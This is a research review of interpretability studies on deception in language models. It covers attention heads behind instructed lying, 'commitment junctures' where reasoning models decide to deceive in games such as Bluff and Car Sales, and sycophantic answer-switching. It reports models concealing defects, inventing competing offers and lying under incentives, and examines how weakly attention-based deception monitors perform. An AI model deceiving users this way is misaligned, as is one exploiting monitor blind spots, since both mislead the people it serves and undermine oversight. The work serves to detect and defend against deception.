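The logit lens has two weaknesses as evidence here. Huan and colleagues acknowledge that the model also makes these early guesses when it tells the truth. The lens also reads only the residual stream, so it can't show that the template tokens contribute to the lie. To test whether they do, the researchers removed components and measured how well the model still lied, averaging over 200 examples.

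Their "liar score" gives a correct answer 0, gibberish 3, an unconvincing lie 6 and a convincing lie 9. An appendix describes a slightly different scale, on which a language model rates answers from 1 for the truth to 10 for the best lie. A lower score doesn't always mean a more honest model, since an intervention that breaks the model so that it produces gibberish would lower the score from 9 to 3. The researchers inspected answers by hand and report that, where the effects were largest, individual answers typically scored 0 or 9.

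To test a path, Huan and colleagues blocked attention from the template tokens to chosen earlier tokens, in five neighbouring layers at a time. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that blocking attention in only one layer may not be enough, because information can bypass the block through the residual stream.

| Component removed | Position | Layers where lying suffered most | Type of evidence |
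| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward outputs | Template tokens | About 1–15 | Neither pattern nor head output |
| Attention to the subject, such as "Australia" | Template tokens | Around 10 | Attention pattern |
| Attention to the order, such as "lie" | Template tokens | Around 11–12 | Attention pattern |
| All head outputs | Last token before the answer | Around 13 | Head output |

On this account, the template tokens collect the subject of the question and the instruction to lie, the feedforward layers help turn them into a false answer, and the last token picks up the result. The exact sequence is uncertain because the five-layer windows centred on layers 10 and 12 overlap, covering layers 8 to 12 and 10 to 14, so the two attention steps could happen together.

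In Llama, removing every head output at the last token removes what that token copies directly from the question or the order as well as what it copies from the template, so the result doesn't isolate the template's role. In a replication on another open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Huan and colleagues blocked only the last token's attention to the template tokens. This also impaired lying, in somewhat later layers than in Llama. The evidence that lying depends on the last token attending to the template therefore comes from Qwen.

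The two tests of the attention pattern show that the lie depends on certain connections, which the researchers infer from the damage that blocking them does. They don't compare the attention weights between lying and truthful answers, so even these tests don't show that the pattern looks different when the model lies. A detector that reads attention patterns would need that comparison.

### The truthful case

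When the model was simply asked the question, the template tokens mattered much less. Removing their feedforward outputs barely affected the truthful answer. The one apparent dip, near layer 2, occurred because the automatic scoring didn't recognise the model's phrasing of the right answer. Removing the attention outputs at the template tokens, again five layers at a time, also had little effect.

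This second test is broader than the one for lies, in which the researchers blocked only particular connections. If the model can do without everything its heads write at the template tokens, it can presumably do without what they copy from "Australia". So the difference between the two cases looks real, at least for simple factual questions.

Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the template tokens specifically for lying, but their comparison does not establish this. The model already predicts "Canberra" at the question mark, so a truthful answer needs little further work. A lie needs another step, because the model has to reject that answer and find a different one. Many honest tasks also need another step, such as naming the country's second-largest city, replying in French, or listing cities without repetition, which is the kind of task that *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025)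 examines. If blocking attention to the template tokens disrupted those answers as well, the model would be using the tokens to follow instructions in general. Template tokens also store information in image-generation models, where no lying is involved, according to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

### A few heads carry most of the effect

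Huan and colleagues then removed attention heads one at a time by setting them to zero, each time choosing the head whose removal reduced lying the most when added to the earlier removals. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and nearly always answered falsely when told to lie. With 12 of the 1,024 heads removed, the rate of false answers when the model was told to lie fell to the rate at which it got the same questions wrong when asked plainly.

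This finding concerns head outputs, so it doesn't show that these 12 heads attend to the word "lie". The effect seems to extend to longer answers. When told to make something up about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

The researchers don't report what happens when they remove 12 heads at random. They tested general knowledge only for a different intervention, which adds a vector to the residual stream to make the model more honest. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was about 0.60 with that intervention and 0.61 without it. These results don't show whether a model without the 12 heads would still follow other instructions.

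Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) had already suggested in *Localizing Lying in Llama* that a small set of heads controls instructed lying. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat to judge easy statements as true or false. They chose statements that a smaller model judged correctly with high confidence, so that a wrong answer was unlikely to be a mistake. The true/false format also helps distinguish lying from confusion, because a confused model scores about 50%, whereas a model must work out the truth and then reverse it to get nearly everything wrong.

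At first the model didn't lie consistently, because it tended to say "False" whatever the statement. Starting its reply with a phrase like "The statement is definitely" mostly fixed this. Campbell and colleagues then patched head outputs from an honest run into a lying run at the last 25 tokens. Patching all the heads in layers 19–23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%.

To narrow this down, they left one head at a time out of the patch, tested the result on 50 statements, and kept the 46 heads (0.9% of the model's total) whose absence lowered accuracy. Patching only these heads worked better than patching all five layers. The lying model then got 83% of scientific facts right, compared with 96% for the honest model. Copying the same heads' outputs in the other direction, from a lying run into an honest one, cut accuracy from 96% to about 20%.

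These results all concern head outputs, but one detail fits the pathway in the newer Llama model. Patching the 46 heads at only the last token left accuracy at 9%. Patching them at the last five tokens raised it to 35%, and at the last 15 to 70%. So in this model, too, much of the lie is computed before the final token.

The third study, *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), again mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some analyses of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers patched heads by replacing their output in an honest run with their average output from lying runs, the reverse of most of Campbell's tests. They used 20 instructions to lie, with up to 100 examples each. Patching most heads individually made almost no difference, and the most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15. Patching a handful of the top heads together produced most of the effect on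 the answer, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

Huan and colleagues did not run this check against random heads. Averaging over many statements should remove whatever is particular to each one and leave what the lying runs have in common. If the averages are enough to change the answer, the heads probably carry something like "give the opposite answer" rather than a particular falsehood.

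Another study of the same model found a change at the same depth. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, broke the residual stream down into many features and compared them under a neutral prompt, an instruction to be truthful and an instruction to deceive. The instruction to deceive shifted the features sharply around layers 10–15, while the other two prompts gave results similar to each other. The agreement between the three studies makes this location more credible for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it is little evidence about other models.

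### Following an order or deceiving?

The main confound in these experiments is that lying prompts and honest prompts contain different words. Huan's truthful prompts contain no word like "lie" for the template tokens to attend to, so attention from the template to the instruction to lie can't appear in them. A head that attends to "lie" may attend to instructions in general, and might attend just as strongly to "answer in French". In that case, removing the head would stop the lie because the model would no longer receive the instruction.

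The most obvious control is to reword the instruction to lie. Yang and colleagues wrote 156 versions for their analysis of the residual stream, and Campbell and colleagues tested their 46 attention heads on prompts they hadn't used to select those heads. Three of those prompts are nearly identical, which makes them easy to compare. The table gives accuracy on scientific facts, where the honest model scored 96%.

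| Manner in which the model must answer | Correct before patching | Correct after patching 46 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "inaccurate" | 2.5% | 44.0% |
| "lying" | 2.5% | 88.1% |
| "deceptive" | 8.2% | 88.7% |

The model gave false answers under all three orders, but patching restored the true answer far less often when the order was only to be inaccurate. The gap also appeared with two other openings for the model's reply. If the heads carried only "give the wrong answer", the three rows should be similar. They may carry something closer to deceit, or they may respond to the vocabulary of deceit. These results can't separate the two, because Campbell's team selected the heads with a prompt that called the model "incorrect, lying, and deceitful".

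Researchers who vary the wording of the prompt are still ordering the model to answer falsely. A stronger control would use the same words and get different behaviour, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* explains why this is impossible at the positions that matter here. Before the model writes anything, the prompt completely determines its activations, and therefore its attention patterns, so one prompt can't produce both a lying and an honest pattern at the same template token. The paper tested closely matched prompts instead, but the model lied in only 56–59% of cases with the matched wording, compared with about 80% with the original. Any difference inside the model could therefore come from the difference in how often it lied.

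One way around this is to keep the instruction to lie and vary the question, since models sometimes fail to lie when told to. Yang and colleagues compared successful and failed lies by following the residual stream from layer to layer. Failed lies resembled successful ones along one direction, which seems to track the instruction, and honest answers along another, which seems to track what the model actually did. A classifier using these two directions and a third, for truth and falsehood, distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, or 77% for instructions not used in training, compared with 33% for guessing.

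So the residual stream contains information beyond the wording of the instruction to lie. Nobody has shown this for the attention heads, because the patching experiment didn't compare successful lies with failed ones.

At each layer, Yang and colleagues computed a direction for factuality by taking the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements. The directions under honest and lying prompts nearly coincided in the early layers, began to diverge around layer 9, and ended up almost opposite. On the researchers' scale from 0 (no rotation) to 2 (complete reversal), lying scored 1.45.

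They then told the model that Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and asked where the plant is from Bob's point of view. The direction for left and right rotated in the same way, with a score of 1.40. Taking Bob's view requires reversing left and right but not lying, so rotation can't by itself indicate deception. The published patching covers only orders to lie. Patching the heads in layers 13 to 15 during the spatial task would show whether they also contribute to reversals that don't involve lying.

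Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads by how much each head's output at the last prompt token differed between lying and honest prompts. A second ranking used prompts in which a user states a false belief and the model may agree without being told to lie. In seven models, the two rankings shared between 25% and 74% of their top heads, and these shared heads can't be responding only to the word "lie".

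Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because certain heads are active in almost every task. In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists shared 6 of their top 15 heads, hardly more than the 5 of 15 that Pandey found when one of the tasks involved no judgement of correctness. In Qwen3-8B they shared 25 of 34, which is harder to attribute to such heads. Pandey also traced connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B and another model, Phi-4, and found that the same connections had nearly the same causal effects when the model lied on instruction, agreed with a false belief or judged a plain statement. This suggests that a model told to lie uses components that assess truth as well as components that read the instruction. Small sets of heads also have a large influence on behaviours other than lying. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that four heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct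 account for most of the model's agreement with a user's opinion.

### Lies with a motive but no order

If the heads and paths described here are involved in deception generally, they should also matter when nobody tells the model to lie. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a role and a goal, such as a Volkswagen salesman who must make the company look good, and asked whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident. Some scenarios came from the MASK benchmark and others from GPT-4o. The factuality direction rotated in these scenarios too, and the paths through the residual stream resembled those seen when the model was told to lie.

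The researchers also applied the classifier trained on ordered lies to this setting, where it had to separate lies, truthful answers given despite the motive to lie, and answers given under an instruction to be honest. It was right 68% of the time, which they note is well above the 33% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that the classifier can tell a motivated lie from a truthful answer given under the same pressure. With groups of equal size, a classifier could score 67% by recognising the instruction to be honest every time and guessing between the other two groups. A classifier trained on the motivated cases reached 82%, which is too high for this shortcut to explain, but it may have detected differences between the scenarios that produced lies and those that produced truthful answers.

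The test of motivated lies used the residual stream, not attention patterns or head outputs, so it doesn't extend the result for layers 13 to 15 beyond lies the model was told to tell.

These attention findings may not extend to lies that the model was not told to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a lie-detecting probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 when the prompt told the model to deceive, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies that no instruction asked for. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the attention studies also used, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A classifier trained on attention to an order to lie could easily fail in the same way, because the prompt would contain no such order when the model lies without being told to.

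In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 87.5% of cases when instructed to and in 9.4% when lying was merely useful. The instructed prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the gap doesn't reflect the instruction alone, but it shows how far a model's ability to lie on request can exceed its tendency to lie. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role-playing prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer would be wrongly labelled a lie. This is less of a concern for Campbell's true/false questions, where scoring near zero requires the model to track the truth, than for an invented biography.

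Most of the missing experiments are straightforward. Researchers could block attention to the template tokens while the model follows a harmless but demanding instruction, or remove Huan's 12 heads and ask for an answer in French. They could also patch the heads from layers 13 to 15 in the Volkswagen scenario, using stricter controls. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which studies deception that no prompt asks for, also swaps in head outputs from unrelated deceptive runs as a control. To test the attention pattern itself, researchers would need a prompt that sometimes produces a lie and sometimes the truth, and would have to record where the heads attend once the model has started to write. Because the prompt is the same in both cases, its wording couldn't explain a difference in attention.

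## Can attention show when a reasoning model commits to deceiving?

*The Point of No Return*, which Scott Merrill and Shashank Srivastava published in May 2026, comes closest to this experiment. Merrill and Srivastava studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning (a reasoning trace) before they act. They gave a model the same prompt many times and kept one deceptive and one honest response. They looked for the sentence in the trace after which deception becomes much more likely, and tested whether they could identify it from attention patterns.

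### Five settings where deception pays

In each setting, the model plays a role with information that the other side lacks.

| Setting | Why deception pays | What counts as deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bluff, a card game | The first player with no cards left wins | Playing a card that doesn't match the announced rank |
| Maze Guide | The guide earns more if the other player takes longer to get out | Recommending a direction that isn't on a shortest path |
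| Investment Advisor | The worst product for the investor pays the highest commission | Recommending that product |
| Car Sales | The seller wants to sell at the asking price | Concealing a known defect |
| Offer Negotiation | The job candidate wants higher pay | Claiming a better competing offer that doesn't exist |

The software that runs each setting holds all the hidden information, so it can label every action automatically. The four models are GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and three smaller "R1-Distill" models based on Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B.

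No prompt tells the model to deceive, but some come close. The Maze Guide's stated goal is to keep the other player in the maze for longer, and the car seller has to choose between actions named DISCLOSE_ISSUE and CONCEAL_ISSUE. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that if a prompt supplies the role and the goal, a deceptive response doesn't show that the model came up with the deceptive strategy itself. The settings are still useful because a monitor has to catch harmful deception wherever the goal came from. But the results may not apply to a model that deceives to pursue a goal no prompt gave it.

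Maze Guide has the weakest label for deception. As Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even an honest mistake. The prompt lists the shortest directions, so the model doesn't have to work them out, but a small model could still misread them. Shkolnikov recommends comparing falsehoods that bring the model an advantage with falsehoods that don't. Researchers could do this in Maze Guide by paying the guide a flat fee and checking whether it still gives bad directions.

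### Finding the sentence where the odds change

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each sentence matters in mathematical reasoning by having the model continue many times with and without that sentence and comparing the final answers. Merrill and Srivastava applied this idea to deception by cutting a reasoning trace after a given sentence, having the model write 50 new continuations, and counting how many ended in a deceptive action.

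The paper calls a sentence a commitment juncture if it changes the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 30 of 50 after it, the share rises from 20% to 60% and the sentence is a deceptive juncture. A fall of the same size would make it an honest juncture. A juncture describes only a change in what the model is likely to do next and, despite the name, doesn't show that the model has formed an intention.

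Testing every sentence would take too much compute. For a deceptive trace, the researchers used a binary search to find roughly where the rate passes 50%, then tested more sentences around the largest jump. They tested an average of 14 to 15 positions per trace, and the traces average 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model. The full dataset has 2,500 deceptive and 2,500 honest traces for each model in each setting, and took about 24 GPUs six weeks to produce.

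With 50 samples per rate, the difference between two neighbouring rates has a standard error of at most about 10 points, so the threshold is at least about three standard errors. With 14 comparisons per trace, noise alone would create a false deceptive juncture in at most about 2% of traces. That is much lower than most of the observed frequencies, but about the same as the frequency for Qwen-14B in Offer Negotiation, where only 2.0% of deceptive traces have a deceptive juncture.

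Human readers mostly agree with the method. Crowdworkers read snippets from traces that ended in deception. The majority predicted deception for 26.1% of snippets that stopped just before the juncture and called the rest unclear. The share predicted as deceptive rose to 78.7% when snippets included the juncture sentence. Other workers marked the sentence where the decision became clear. Excluding cases they found unclear, the majority chose the same sentence as the method 96.8% of the time.

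| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Honest traces with an honest juncture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

In three of the four models, most deceptive traces contain no deceptive juncture. Even a perfect juncture detector would miss 42% of deceptive traces from Qwen-7B and 84% of those from GPT-OSS-20B.

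Some of these traces may drift towards deception gradually. Others may have little room for a jump, because the deception rate must end at 100% in a deceptive trace and at 0% in an honest one. If a model deceives 90% of the time in some setting, the rate starts at 90%, so in a deceptive trace it can rise by only 10 points unless it falls first. In an honest trace, it has to fall by 90 points. This may be why GPT-OSS-20B has so few deceptive junctures and so many honest ones. Qwen-7B shows the opposite pattern in Maze Guide, where 81.8% of deceptive traces have a deceptive juncture and only 1.6% of honest traces have an honest one.

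### Grounding, concentration and transition

Merrill and Srivastava computed a sentence's attention features from the attention of its last token, so the features cover the juncture sentence itself. A classifier that uses them can flag a juncture after the model has written it and before the model acts, but can't predict the juncture before it is written.

Grounding features measure where the last token attends, for example how much it favours the current sentence over earlier text. The main one is a ratio:

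G = a_C / (a_C + a_P)

Here a_C is the attention per token on the current sentence, and a_P is the attention per token on an earlier stretch of text, such as the previous sentence or a recent window. The full formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. In the invented example below, each current sentence has 10 tokens and the earlier stretch is the 20 tokens before it.

| | Attention on current sentence | Attention on previous 20 tokens | G |
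| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First boundary | 0.15 (0.015 per token) | 0.30 (0.015 per token) | 0.015 / 0.030 = 0.50 |
| Next boundary | 0.30 (0.030 per token) | 0.20 (0.010 per token) | 0.030 / 0.040 = 0.75 |

The rest of the attention goes to older text, including the prompt. At the first boundary, the last token gives equal attention per token to both stretches. At the next boundary, it gives the current sentence three times as much.

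Concentration features measure how widely the token spreads its attention, regardless of which tokens receive it. They include attention entropy and the shares of attention going to the top one and top five earlier tokens. Transition features measure how grounding and concentration change along the trace. The simplest is the difference from the previous boundary, which is 0.25 in the example. Others compare the current value with the average, lowest or highest value so far, or take the slope over the last three boundaries. Merrill and Srivastava summarised all of these across heads and layers by their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, so the classifier's inputs don't identify which head shifted its attention.

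Some of these features may partly measure length and position. If the last few tokens of a sentence always get a fixed share of attention, a short sentence will have more attention per token than a long one. The gap from the lowest value so far tends to grow over a trace, because there are more earlier values to compare with. Junctures come somewhat past the middle of a trace on average, so position alone might help predict them.

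The paper doesn't include a baseline that uses only length and position, which would show how much this matters. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They trained probes on activations to find the essential steps in a mathematical solution, and found that a step's length and position correlated only weakly with the probes' predictions.

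### Predicting junctures in new settings

To test whether the features generalise, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of the five settings and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each setting in turn. The table shows the average AUROC for deceptive junctures, with standard errors. The last column combines attention features with activations compressed to their principal components.

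| Model | Attention features | Raw activations | Difference | Attention plus compressed activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.673 ± 0.024 | 0.645 ± 0.014 | +0.028 | 0.708 ± 0.017 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.641 ± 0.014 | 0.705 ± 0.022 | −0.064 | 0.701 ± 0.014 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.729 ± 0.009 | 0.714 ± 0.016 | +0.015 | 0.755 ± 0.012 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.707 ± 0.012 | 0.653 ± 0.014 | +0.054 | 0.728 ± 0.006 |

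Attention scores higher on three of the four models, but the lead is clear only on Qwen-14B, where it is about 2.9 times its standard error. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-7B, the lead is about one standard error or less. On Llama-8B, attention loses by about 2.5 standard errors. (These calculations treat the two scores as independent, which isn't quite right because both come from the same traces.)

Combining the two beat either one alone on every model except Llama-8B, so they seem to carry partly different information.

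Attention's advantage was larger when the classifiers were trained on just one setting. Attention then scored 0.667 on Qwen-14B and 0.688 on Qwen-7B, compared with 0.584 and 0.644 for raw activations. It still scored lower than activations on Llama-8B, at 0.618 to 0.636. Attention gives a classifier far fewer features than activations do, which may make it less likely to learn quirks of the training setting. But this can't be the whole explanation, because compressing the activations to 128 components raised their score on Qwen-14B only to 0.601.

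Classifiers that counted words and word pairs did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.544 at best. The words that accompany commitment differ between settings. For example, "commission" and "risk" are common in Investment Advisor, while "lying" is common in Bluff.

The text may still contain the signal, since the crowdworkers found the decision much easier to predict once they had read the juncture sentence. A language model that reads the trace would therefore be a more demanding comparison, though it wouldn't necessarily outperform attention. When Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro judge which reasoning steps mattered, it was right at most 60% of the time, while their activation probes reached 80% or more.

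Among the attention features, grounding alone did about as well as the full set, with AUROCs from 0.648 to 0.721, while concentration alone scored 0.573 to 0.642. Where the model attends therefore seems to matter more than how widely it spreads its attention. A study that measured only attention entropy would miss much of the signal.

Merrill and Srivastava also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the classifier relies on changes in attention rather than on its level. For the three models they describe, transition features accounted for 72% to 86% of feature importance in classifiers trained on one setting. But they define five transition features for every static one, so transition features would account for about 83% even if all features were equally useful. Static grounding features alone also did about as well as grounding transitions on three models, and only slightly worse on Qwen-14B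 (0.693 against 0.715).

### Was the comparison fair to activations?

These results don't show that attention reveals something a good linear probe would miss, because Merrill and Srivastava didn't test one. They gave the last token's vector at the final layer to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. A decision tree splits on one number at a time, so it is poorly suited to a signal spread thinly over thousands of numbers. A linear probe can find such a signal easily because it takes a weighted sum of all the numbers.

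The choice of the final layer probably matters less. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive arguments in Llama and Qwen models, including R1-Distill versions. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined only slightly after that. Long and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the true-or-false answer it was about to give. They found that the signal peaked around layer 14 of 32 and lasted into later layers.

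A more serious problem may be that the activation classifier used one token and one layer, while the attention features summarise all layers and compare the sentence with earlier text. Nikankin and colleagues, who worked with three of the same four models, found that no probe on a single layer or position matched their full probe, which used every layer and averaged over a step's tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues also combined layers in their deception probes, using six depths from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

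However, Merrill and Srivastava tested activation features that measure change from earlier sentences, and these mostly did slightly worse than the current activations. Simply adding history therefore doesn't close the gap.

Better activation probes can find commitment points in ordinary reasoning and transfer to new tasks. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) trained an attention probe on mathematics problems to detect when a model had settled on its final answer. Despite its name, the probe pools activations and doesn't read the model's attention patterns. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fired at the right sentence or shortly after in 92% of traces from the same dataset, and in 69% to 97% on other mathematics, logic and science problems. It hit the exact sentence in only 20% to 27%. The high detection rates don't show that this probe would beat the juncture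 classifiers, whose task was closer to finding the exact sentence. The probe would still be a much better test of what activations contain.

### Deception or decisions in general?

Attention features predict honest junctures about as well as deceptive ones, with AUROCs from 0.660 to 0.711. (Merrill and Srivastava write that attention beats raw activations on all four models here, but their figures show this for only two.) So the features may detect that the model has settled on an action, whether or not it is deceptive. One deceptive juncture in Bluff begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is", which could introduce almost any decision.

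Reasoning models also settle on answers abruptly in tasks that don't involve deception. Scalena and colleagues stopped models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. In GPT-OSS-20B, the sentence that most increased the model's confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the sentence with the next largest effect. That sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the dataset. The same model's deceptive junctures come 57% of the way through on average. The similarity is notable, even though Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence, which makes a large jump easier to find.

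*Why2Speak* (2026) also found a late decision in models that can decline to act, though this one didn't involve deception. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, little better than the 0.63 from the text alone. At the end of the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976.

Not every study finds a sudden change. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), linear probes became steadily better at predicting misaligned responses as they received more of the reasoning, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) rising from 50 to between 75 and 80. But averaging over many traces can hide sudden changes, because the average will rise smoothly if each trace jumps at a different point.

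Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could sometimes detect a model's decision to use a tool before the model had written any reasoning. In *The Point of No Return*, both traces in a pair start from the same prompt, so a decision already made at that point can't explain how they came to differ. A probe applied before the reasoning could at most measure how likely the model is to deceive in that situation.

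A classifier that appears to detect a decision may also just be detecting the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained classifiers on activations just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B, the classifiers identified the candidate it was about to mention 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. With a different model, task and type of classifier, the final answer was easier to identify than the next mention. But a juncture sentence often states the choice, so a classifier could be responding to what the model has just written or is about to write.

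The most direct test would be to train a classifier to distinguish deceptive junctures from honest ones. If its AUROC on new settings stayed near 0.5, the attention features would be detecting decisions rather than deception. Researchers could also run the existing deception classifier on mathematics problems, where it should flag very little.

Repeating the main test without Maze Guide would also be worthwhile, because that setting supplies about 37% of Qwen-14B's deceptive traces with a juncture, and Qwen-14B is the only model on which attention clearly leads.

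### Replacing the outputs of selected heads

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether attention heads help cause the deceptive sentence. For each deceptive juncture, they paired the deceptive sentence with an honest one the model had written after the same earlier text. They copied the outputs of selected heads from the honest sentence into the deceptive one, token by token, and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of writing the deceptive sentence.

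They chose the heads by using gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each one, which is much faster than testing every head separately. They took the smallest group that cut the sentence's probability per token by at least half on validation examples from Bluff, then tested the same heads in the other settings. The table gives the average reduction there.

| Model | Heads replaced | Honest outputs, same earlier text | Deceptive outputs, unrelated traces | Random heads |
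| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% ± 8.0 | 18.7% ± 6.4 | 12.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% ± 5.0 | 20.6% ± 4.9 | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% ± 4.8 | 21.0% ± 3.0 | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% ± 5.0 | 69.1% ± 4.6 | 28.8% |

The Qwen-7B results cover three new settings, and the results for the other models cover four. In every model, the selected heads had far larger effects than random heads. Random heads from the same layers also had much smaller effects, between 4.7% and 31.4%.

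It is less clear whether the replacement outputs need to be honest to have this effect. For the two Qwen models, honest outputs had a much larger effect than deceptive outputs from unrelated traces, but for Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B the difference was only 8 to 10 points, with a standard error of about 6 or 7. In those two models, most of the effect might come from disrupting important heads with any mismatched output.

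Even the Qwen results have another possible explanation. The honest outputs come from the same situation as the original deceptive sentence, while the deceptive replacements come from different situations. A fairer control would take outputs from another deceptive sentence that the model wrote after the same earlier text. Those outputs might also make the exact original sentence less likely, because they belong to different words. The measure has the same weakness, since the model could avoid the original sentence and still deceive in other words.

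A further control would test the same heads on decisions that don't involve deception. *Where CoT Reasoning Commits* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that during ordinary reasoning some heads steadily favour one answer option while others fluctuate. It identified these heads by how strongly each one favours the different options, not by where it attends. If the heads selected in Bluff are of this kind, replacing their outputs would change many sorts of choices, not only whether to deceive.

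Steering gives more direct evidence about behaviour. Merrill and Srivastava averaged the difference between honest and deceptive outputs at the 32 selected heads in Qwen-7B. They then added this average back while the model wrote the 50 tokens after a high-risk point in a trace. Across five settings, with ten such points in each, the average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, and the rate fell in every setting. This is a modest effect in one model, but it can't come from the model just avoiding one particular sentence.

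All of these interventions changed the heads' outputs rather than their attention patterns, so the patching results and the attention-based prediction results do not confirm each other. The attention features also summarise many heads together, so it is unknown whether the heads that influence deception are the ones whose attention shifts at a juncture.

Bogdan and colleagues show how researchers could test the patterns more directly. In mathematical reasoning by R1-Distill Qwen-14B, they found that sentences which attract attention from certain heads tend to have more influence on later text, though the correlation was weak (0.22). To test for causation, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. At a deceptive juncture, researchers could similarly block attention to the current sentence or to recent text, then count how many continuations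 are deceptive.

### What an AUROC of 0.7 means when deception is rare

Merrill and Srivastava collected equal numbers of deceptive and honest traces, but deceptive traces would be much rarer in ordinary use. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports deception rates near zero for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in most of eight customer-service domains when no prompt told the models to deceive. Other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, deceived much more widely.

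Suppose that 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and that a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 gives each response one score. The AUROC alone doesn't determine how many deceptive responses the detector catches at a given threshold, so the table assumes that the scores of deceptive and honest responses follow bell curves of equal width.

| Share of honest responses flagged | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
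| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6 of 100 | 999 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 18 of 100 | 4,995 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 29 of 100 | 9,990 | 0.3% |

With an AUROC of 0.99, the same calculation gives 83 deceptive responses caught and 999 false alarms. The share of correct flags is low mostly because deception is rare. If half of all responses were deceptive, about 75% of flags would be correct at the 10% setting, even with an AUROC of 0.7.

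The juncture classifiers would do worse than the table suggests, because they score sentences rather than whole responses. With 50 sentences per response, flagging 1% of ordinary sentences would produce about 50,000 false alarms, or one for every two responses. Even if each of the 100 deceptive responses contained a juncture, they would catch about six of those responses.

A score near 0.7 could still help decide which responses a slower, more accurate monitor should check. At the 1% setting, a flagged response is between five and six times as likely to be deceptive as an average one, but 94% of the deceptive responses would never reach the slower monitor.

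Merrill and Srivastava also suggest deleting any sentence flagged as a juncture and letting the model continue from the text before it. A false alarm would then require only a little extra computation, so a developer could accept many more of them. Flagging 10% of ordinary sentences would catch about 29% of junctures. The model could still turn to deception again later in the trace.

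## Do sycophancy and hidden triggers show in attention?

Sycophancy and hidden triggers are useful test cases for attention patterns because a known piece of text changes the model's answer. A sycophantic model gives a different answer than it otherwise would because the user disagrees. A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until its input contains a certain word or phrase, then switches to behaviour that someone planted during training. Researchers can check whether attention heads attend to the user's opinion or the trigger, and then whether the answer depends on that attention.

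### Heads that attend to the user's doubt

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They asked it the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common falsehoods. After each answer, they said they didn't think it was right and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was correct, the model switched to an incorrect one 40.7% of the time.

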